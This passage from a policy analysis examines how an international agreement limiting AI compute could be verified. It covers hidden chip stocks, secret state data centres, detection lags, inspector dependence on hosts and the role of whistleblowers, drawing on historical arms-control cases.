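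| Old stock left out of the first declaration | North Korea's plutonium | Chips hoarded before the agreement starts | Chipmakers' sales records, for chips bought openly | Production tracking, location checks | Whether anyone kept good records before the agreement |
| Secret site | Syria's reactor, Iran's plant at Fordow | Undeclared data centre run by the state | Satellites and national intelligence, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents | Any outside sensor, at about 1,000 | How small a site can break the limit |
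| Forbidden work in a permitted building | Iraq's Al Hakam, the Soviet Biopreparat | Training run hidden among customers' jobs | Switching chips off now, network taps and re-running later | Chip counts, satellite images, electricity records | Whether inspectors can recognise a forbidden job |
| False records | Soviet whaling, Japan's tuna logbooks | Altered usage logs, working chips listed as scrap | Figures from suppliers or sealed sensors | Company statements, inspectors who rely on their host | Whether the state controls both sets of figures |

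The proposed mechanisms look most promising against diversion. Nobody now routinely tracks chips after their makers sell them, so investigators have to reconstruct a chip's route afterwards from trade and company records, as Kondi did in *Covert Compute* (2026). Production tracking could reveal a missing delivery within weeks, provided that inspectors also recheck chips they have already seen installed.

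### Chips hoarded before the agreement starts

Production tracking and location checks would miss chips that a state hoarded before the agreement, because both work only on registered chips. Inspectors discovered that North Korea's first declaration was false by dating its plutonium from a few particles, but they would have nothing to sample if chips were hidden in an unknown warehouse.

Sales records are the best substitute. Inspectors could add up all the chips that chipmakers had sold and subtract every chip they could find, much as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium. Computing doesn't use up chips the way hospitals use up growth medium, so the method suits chips better in that respect. However, inspectors would need records from nearly every country, because a chip missing from China's declaration might be in Brazil. The count would also have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors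 accounted for 99% of a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half.

Outside estimates are currently much less accurate than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total includes legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented through the cloud. If the true figure were 2.8 million, China could declare 2 million and hide 800,000, and the declared total would still fall within that range.

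*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remotely accessed chips should be fairly easy to trace through the companies that own them, once the parties decide which country must declare them. Smuggled chips are much harder to trace, because the maker's ledger may list a buyer who passed them on long ago.

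Long negotiations would make the problem worse. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved an average of about 17,000 H100-equivalents a month into China between October 2022 and the end of 2025. The parties could reduce the problem by registering chips as soon as talks begin.

An amnesty might help too. Buying restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so many owners may be hiding them only from American investigators. They would have less reason to do so if the United States promised not to punish anyone for chips listed in the opening declaration. South Korea disclosed its secret laser enrichment while preparing a new declaration. But an amnesty would not persuade a government to declare chips it had hoarded in order to cheat.

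### Three estimates of hidden compute

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. In its model of covert projects, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate for the diverted compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later.

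The table compares this with the estimates by MIRI and by Koopmanschap and Barten. The shares for those two estimates are percentages of the stock of 20.2 million at the end of 2025, while the AI Futures Project assumes a stock of about 200 million by the start of 2029.

| Estimate | What it measures | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Chips that escape monitoring under its draft treaty | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% |
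| Koopmanschap and Barten | Rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster | About 1 million | 5% |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert in the year before a deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million, median 1.5 million | 0.1% to 1.4%, median 0.75% |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is the largest in number of chips, but as a share of the total stock it is much smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten's bound. The absolute numbers differ mostly because the estimates are for different dates, and a stock ten times larger leaves more chips to hide even if inspectors trace a larger share of them.

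The estimates also measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips might lack a known owner, whether or not anyone is hiding them. According to Epoch AI, smaller cloud companies are probably the most important group of owners that it does not list by name. The largest of them, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that could power about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the 3.36 million in this group. So a large part of the gap in the ownership data probably has an innocent explanation.

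MIRI's figure is a researcher's guess about how many chips would remain unmonitored after governments had searched hard. It allows for chips hidden before the agreement and for gaming processors bought in bulk and modified for AI, though the researcher thinks such purchases would be easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming processors out. The researcher knows of no good estimate of how quickly hidden chips would burn out.

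None of the three is a measurement. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A* that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

How much hidden chips matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In one branch of *AI 2040*, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful AI research uses around 100 million. With only 0.5% as much computing power as its lawful rivals, the secret project falls behind them. Under MIRI's draft, which would halt large training runs everywhere, a project with the same 500,000 could be the most powerful AI project in the world. A complete halt therefore requires a far more thorough search for hidden chips than a managed slowdown does.

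### Training runs of days, detection lags of years

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. The table gives the equivalent times for other amounts of hidden compute, assuming the state can connect all of it into one efficient cluster.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months | 8 years |
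| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |

The median detection lag in the historical cases was six years, about seventy times as long as a one-month training run. If inspectors could discover a violation only during the run, they would nearly always be too late.

Preparation takes much longer. At the average rate implied by Epoch AI's median estimate, all the smugglers bringing chips into China would together need about six months to gather 100,000 H100-equivalents. Between late April and mid-May 2025, the alleged Supermicro scheme sent $510 million worth of servers to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy at most about 16,000 H100s, so even a scheme that kept up this pace would need four or five months to gather 100,000. The state also has to build or convert a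 site, install cooling and a power supply, and hire people to run it.

Suppose that the purchases, construction and hiring for a secret training run take eighteen months and the run itself takes one. If inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering the project in any given year, they have a 23% chance of catching it before the run finishes, compared with 1.3% if they can detect only the month of training. To have an 80% chance of catching it before the run finishes, they would need a yearly chance of 64%, over four times as high. Under these assumptions, inspectors gain far more by watching the preparations than by watching for the run itself. They would also find the project before there was a model to copy.

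A hoard removes much of that advantage, because the state already has its chips when the agreement starts and may have finished the building too. If only three months of detectable preparation remained, the chance of discovery before the run ended would be about 5%.

But a single run may not give a state much. Developing a leading model usually takes many experiments and failed attempts, and a violation that must stay hidden for years gives inspectors more time to find it. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to be slow for this reason. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a faster danger. Under Plan A, companies would build up large amounts of compute and publish new methods, some of which regulators would then forbid. A project that secretly used the forbidden methods could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors,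 and might have superintelligence within a week. No inspection system in the historical cases worked that quickly.

### A secret site run by the state

A smuggler has to hide a data centre from the local government, but a state can use its own power company, construction firms and secrecy laws to hide one from foreigners. The state can also close its airspace and withhold electricity records, but other countries can still use satellites and spies without its permission.

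Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if an operator is actively concealing a site, satellites, aircraft and electricity records would each work only partly against one with 100,000 H100-equivalents and would fail against one with 10,000. The larger site would still be difficult to hide because it would draw about 100 megawatts and release the same amount of heat, two-fifths as much as a reactor that made plutonium for ten bombs a year.

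The AI Futures Project considered a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and concluded that it would probably fail. The dam could supply power without the public grid, and the river could carry away the heat. But the state would still have to bring in the chips and employ people who knew about the site.

A state could instead divide 100,000 hidden chips evenly among ten smaller sites. Suppose a single large site would have a 40% chance of exposure each year. If each of the ten small sites had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one was exposed would also be about 40%. Splitting the chips therefore lowers the risk of exposure only if each small site is more than eight times as hard to find as the large one. That might well be true, because a one-megawatt or ten-megawatt site can look much like other buildings. Finding one of the ten would prove a violation but would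 leave 90% of the hidden chips in place.

Proof would normally require a visit, and a state can empty a data centre faster than it can dismantle a reactor because servers can be moved by lorry. Iraqi guards drove equipment out of a camp this way while inspectors waited at the gate. The empty hall would still have far more power and cooling than it needed. That would be strong grounds for suspicion, as it was at Tarmiya, but the owner could say that the servers had never arrived.

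A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably be discovered, though perhaps only after its first training run. A site with 1,000 would probably stay hidden unless someone revealed it. The smaller site would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could mostly ignore it under that limit, but it could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

### Forbidden training in a permitted data centre

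A large commercial data centre offers the same kind of cover that Al Hakam gave Iraq. Until network taps and re-running work as a complete system, only switching chips off would reliably stop a forbidden run. With a working system, inspectors would probably catch a run that used 1% of a site, if they could recognise it when they sampled it.

To make forbidden research easier to recognize, MIRI suggests that developers report every training run above 10^22 FLOP, including all the code, and that software compare the code with a list of approved methods. By default, the list would include all the major methods already known. Any other method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if inspectors didn't understand its purpose. Someone could still run an approved method for too long, so inspectors would also have to add up the computing used.

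A state could also avoid most of the training by stealing a finished model. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China might want to steal model weights, training algorithms or practical know-how, as well as chips. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing to adapt the model. MIRI's draft would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. The largest cluster it would allow outside monitored sites, 16 H100s, could perform that many operations in six months. Good security at lawful data centres would therefore help to enforce the limit, although none of the mechanisms for counting chips depends on that security.

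An open breach could be even quicker than a secret one. If a state expelled the inspectors from a site the size of Colossus 2, its 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six hours and 10^26 in under three days. Other states would know about the breach at once, but their diplomats would barely have time to meet before the run finished. By comparison, North Korea took more than three years to go from withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to testing a nuclear weapon.

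The AI Futures Project proposes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a state that broke the deal would expect to lose them. This might deter a state from expelling inspectors, but governments would have to put their most valuable computers within a rival's reach. It would also do nothing about computers whose location the rival did not know.

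### What computation leaves behind

Inspectors found uranium particles at Kalaye in Iran even after a renovation, and plutonium traces at Yongbyon in North Korea revealed work done three years earlier. A chip used for a forbidden run, by contrast, looks like any other used chip, and its owner can erase the memory. Logs, meter readings and recorded traffic can preserve evidence of the run, but only if someone installed the recording equipment beforehand. Inspectors who reach an unmonitored site a month late may learn its computing capacity, but not what it computed.

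A model may hold some evidence of the chips used to develop it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of the restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This is plausible in principle, because chips and number formats differ in how they round calculations, and some of those differences could carry over into a model's weights or answers. If the method proves reliable, it could show that a developer had access to a prohibited type of chip.

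Fingerprinting a model to identify the type of chip that trained it would be a much weaker tool than swipe sampling. Knowing the chip type would not establish how many chips there were, who owned them or where they were. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad, so a fingerprint would not prove smuggling. A state that expected the test could train on older or domestically made chips. Researchers also need a copy of the model or some way to query it, which they would not have if an army kept the model to itself.

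That limitation already affects private companies' models. Lohn observed in April 2026 that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. An intelligence service that suspected that a forbidden model existed would be in the same position. But because models are easy to copy, a spy or a disaffected engineer could carry one out on a drive, which would be better evidence than Pasechnik could bring from Leningrad. The violator can make hidden backups just as easily, so shutting down the site would not get rid of the model.

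### Few suppliers and falling compute needs

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) call compute a particularly effective point of intervention compared with data and algorithms. Their case looks strongest for chip production and very large data centres. A handful of companies make the leading chips and the machines that produce them, whereas thousands of fishing boats caught the world's tuna. A big data centre also draws more power than most industrial buildings and has to keep running for as long as its owner uses it.

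These advantages shrink if developers need less computing to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 300 after five years, which would fit into three shipping containers. Lowering the legal limit to keep up would not make those containers easier to find. Tracking new chips would still work, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, because inspectors follow each chip separately. But every chip that escaped tracking earlier would become more useful to a violator, which would partly cancel the benefit of old chips wearing out.

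MIRI would slow this trend by restricting research into better methods. The AI Futures Project would also restrict this research and let lawful projects advance mainly by adding chips, because methods spread to secret projects while chips do not. The AI Futures Project would still make AI research public, so that no company or government could hide a dangerous discovery.

In an online discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one critic called this openness a serious mistake. The critic expected researchers eventually to publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another participant doubted that small groups would find such a method, attributing about 90% of algorithmic progress to larger scale. If the critic is right, a limit on compute would only delay a superhuman system, though the limit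 would also slow the discovery of methods that could undermine it if algorithmic progress depends on scale as heavily as the other participant estimated.

Inspections that reveal secrets could also make verification harder. When the critic proposed stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any breakthrough. Each could run it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had.

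Years into a halt, the parties might no longer know how much a hidden cluster could achieve. MIRI discusses a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a violator might plausibly have and report its progress. Inspectors would then know how small a site they needed to find. MIRI is undecided about the idea because the project would do the work that the agreement exists to prevent.

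### Inspectors who depend on their host

In the 1920s, German liaison officers warned sites of upcoming Allied inspections, and Soviet whaling inspectors worked for the ministry that set the production targets. In both cases real inspectors wrote real reports, which made the records look better than they were.

Inspectors at a data centre would depend on the operator's engineers to tell them which cables carried which traffic, where the spare servers were and what a strange reading meant. If the operator also chose the jobs to re-run or supplied the only copy of the logs, the inspectors would be checking its account against evidence it had selected or provided itself.

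Advance warning can make even frequent visits much less effective. If a surprise visit has a 50% chance of revealing a violation, but the host learns of nine visits in ten in advance and hides the evidence, twenty visits have a 64% chance of revealing it. Without warnings, five visits would have a 97% chance. An inspectorate with too few staff could therefore detect more by stopping leaks about its schedule than by hiring.

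Mechanisms would hold up best if they gave inspectors evidence that the host can't change later. In Cankaya's design, the inspector already holds the hashes of the traffic when it asks the operator to explain them. The host also can't change a foreign memory maker's sales figures or a satellite image. It could alter pictures that a camera sends through its network, so inspectors would need a way to verify that nobody has done so. Serial-number labels are weaker still, and smugglers have allegedly used a hair dryer to tamper with them.

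Many of the proposals would leave routine enforcement to national authorities. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. A national regulator might inspect private companies strictly but leave the army's data centres alone. The other country would need its own people at military sites, or at least an agreed way to establish that those sites had too few chips to matter. Neither government has yet accepted such an arrangement.

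MIRI's draft suggests placing auditors from both countries inside companies that used to do advanced research. It cites the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, but those inspectors work under their own country's laws, with operators who want to keep their licences. Two Chinese auditors at OpenAI, or two Americans at DeepSeek, would have a much less willing host. They might still be useful, because a sudden refusal to let them into a meeting or a building would itself be a warning.

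### Whistleblowers and interviews

People with inside knowledge helped expose four of the twelve violations compared earlier: Soviet whaling, Soviet biological weapons, Iraqi biological weapons and Libyan centrifuges. They often supplied details that no sensor could have provided. But these four violations took an average of 17 years to come to light, with a median of ten years, compared with a median of six for all twelve. The record supports using insiders to find out what happened, but gives much less reason to expect them to speak within the month that a training run might take.

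Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Of the four proposals that set a compute threshold, only MIRI's includes either kind of measure. This gap is surprising because these measures need no new technology and are among the few that could reveal a small hidden site.

Small sites also have fewer people who could reveal the secret. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, cutting their number from 300 to 30 lowers the chance of a leak that year from 26% to 3%. The state can reduce the number further by telling most of the staff a cover story. A technician can replace faulty servers without knowing what they compute. Similarly, many people at Biopreparat really were working on medicines.

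A public list of declared sites would make that cover story harder to maintain, because the technician could see that the building was not on the list without understanding anything about AI training. Governments would probably insist on leaving military sites off the public list, and a cheating government could tell its staff that theirs was one of those sites. The list would still make electricians, drivers and builders possible witnesses, and they would be present during the long preparation, when a warning is most useful.

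Inspectors could also track the leading researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks the most important group probably numbers in the hundreds. One of its researchers guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on advanced AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. Checking where 500 people work is manageable. If a dozen of them moved to an obscure institute and stopped publishing, inspectors would have a reason to ask for interviews.

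This would work less well against a state that trained new researchers in secret, and it is becoming less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Only two of the eight proposals include it, and Scher co-wrote both. It would also restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and a government could use the same records to stop dissidents from leaving.

How much inspectors learn from an interview depends on what the witness risks by answering honestly. Soviet scientists believed that the KGB was watching them, and Iraqi staff had reason to fear their government. An inspector who questions an engineer in front of an official will mostly hear the official's version. It would help to interview witnesses in private, offer asylum to them and their families, and let inspectors choose whom to question, although a state could still coach its employees. Inspectors would learn more by asking several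 people separately about checkable details, such as delivery dates or the number of racks, than by asking whether anyone had broken the treaty.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to produce reliable lie detectors during the 2030s. In its scenario, officials who refuse to take the test have to explain why, and cheating becomes much harder. If such a device worked, it could help expose a hoard of chips missing from all sales records, since at least a few people would have to know where the chips were. No agreement could depend on it today, and a state already cheating would have a strong reason to dispute its accuracy.
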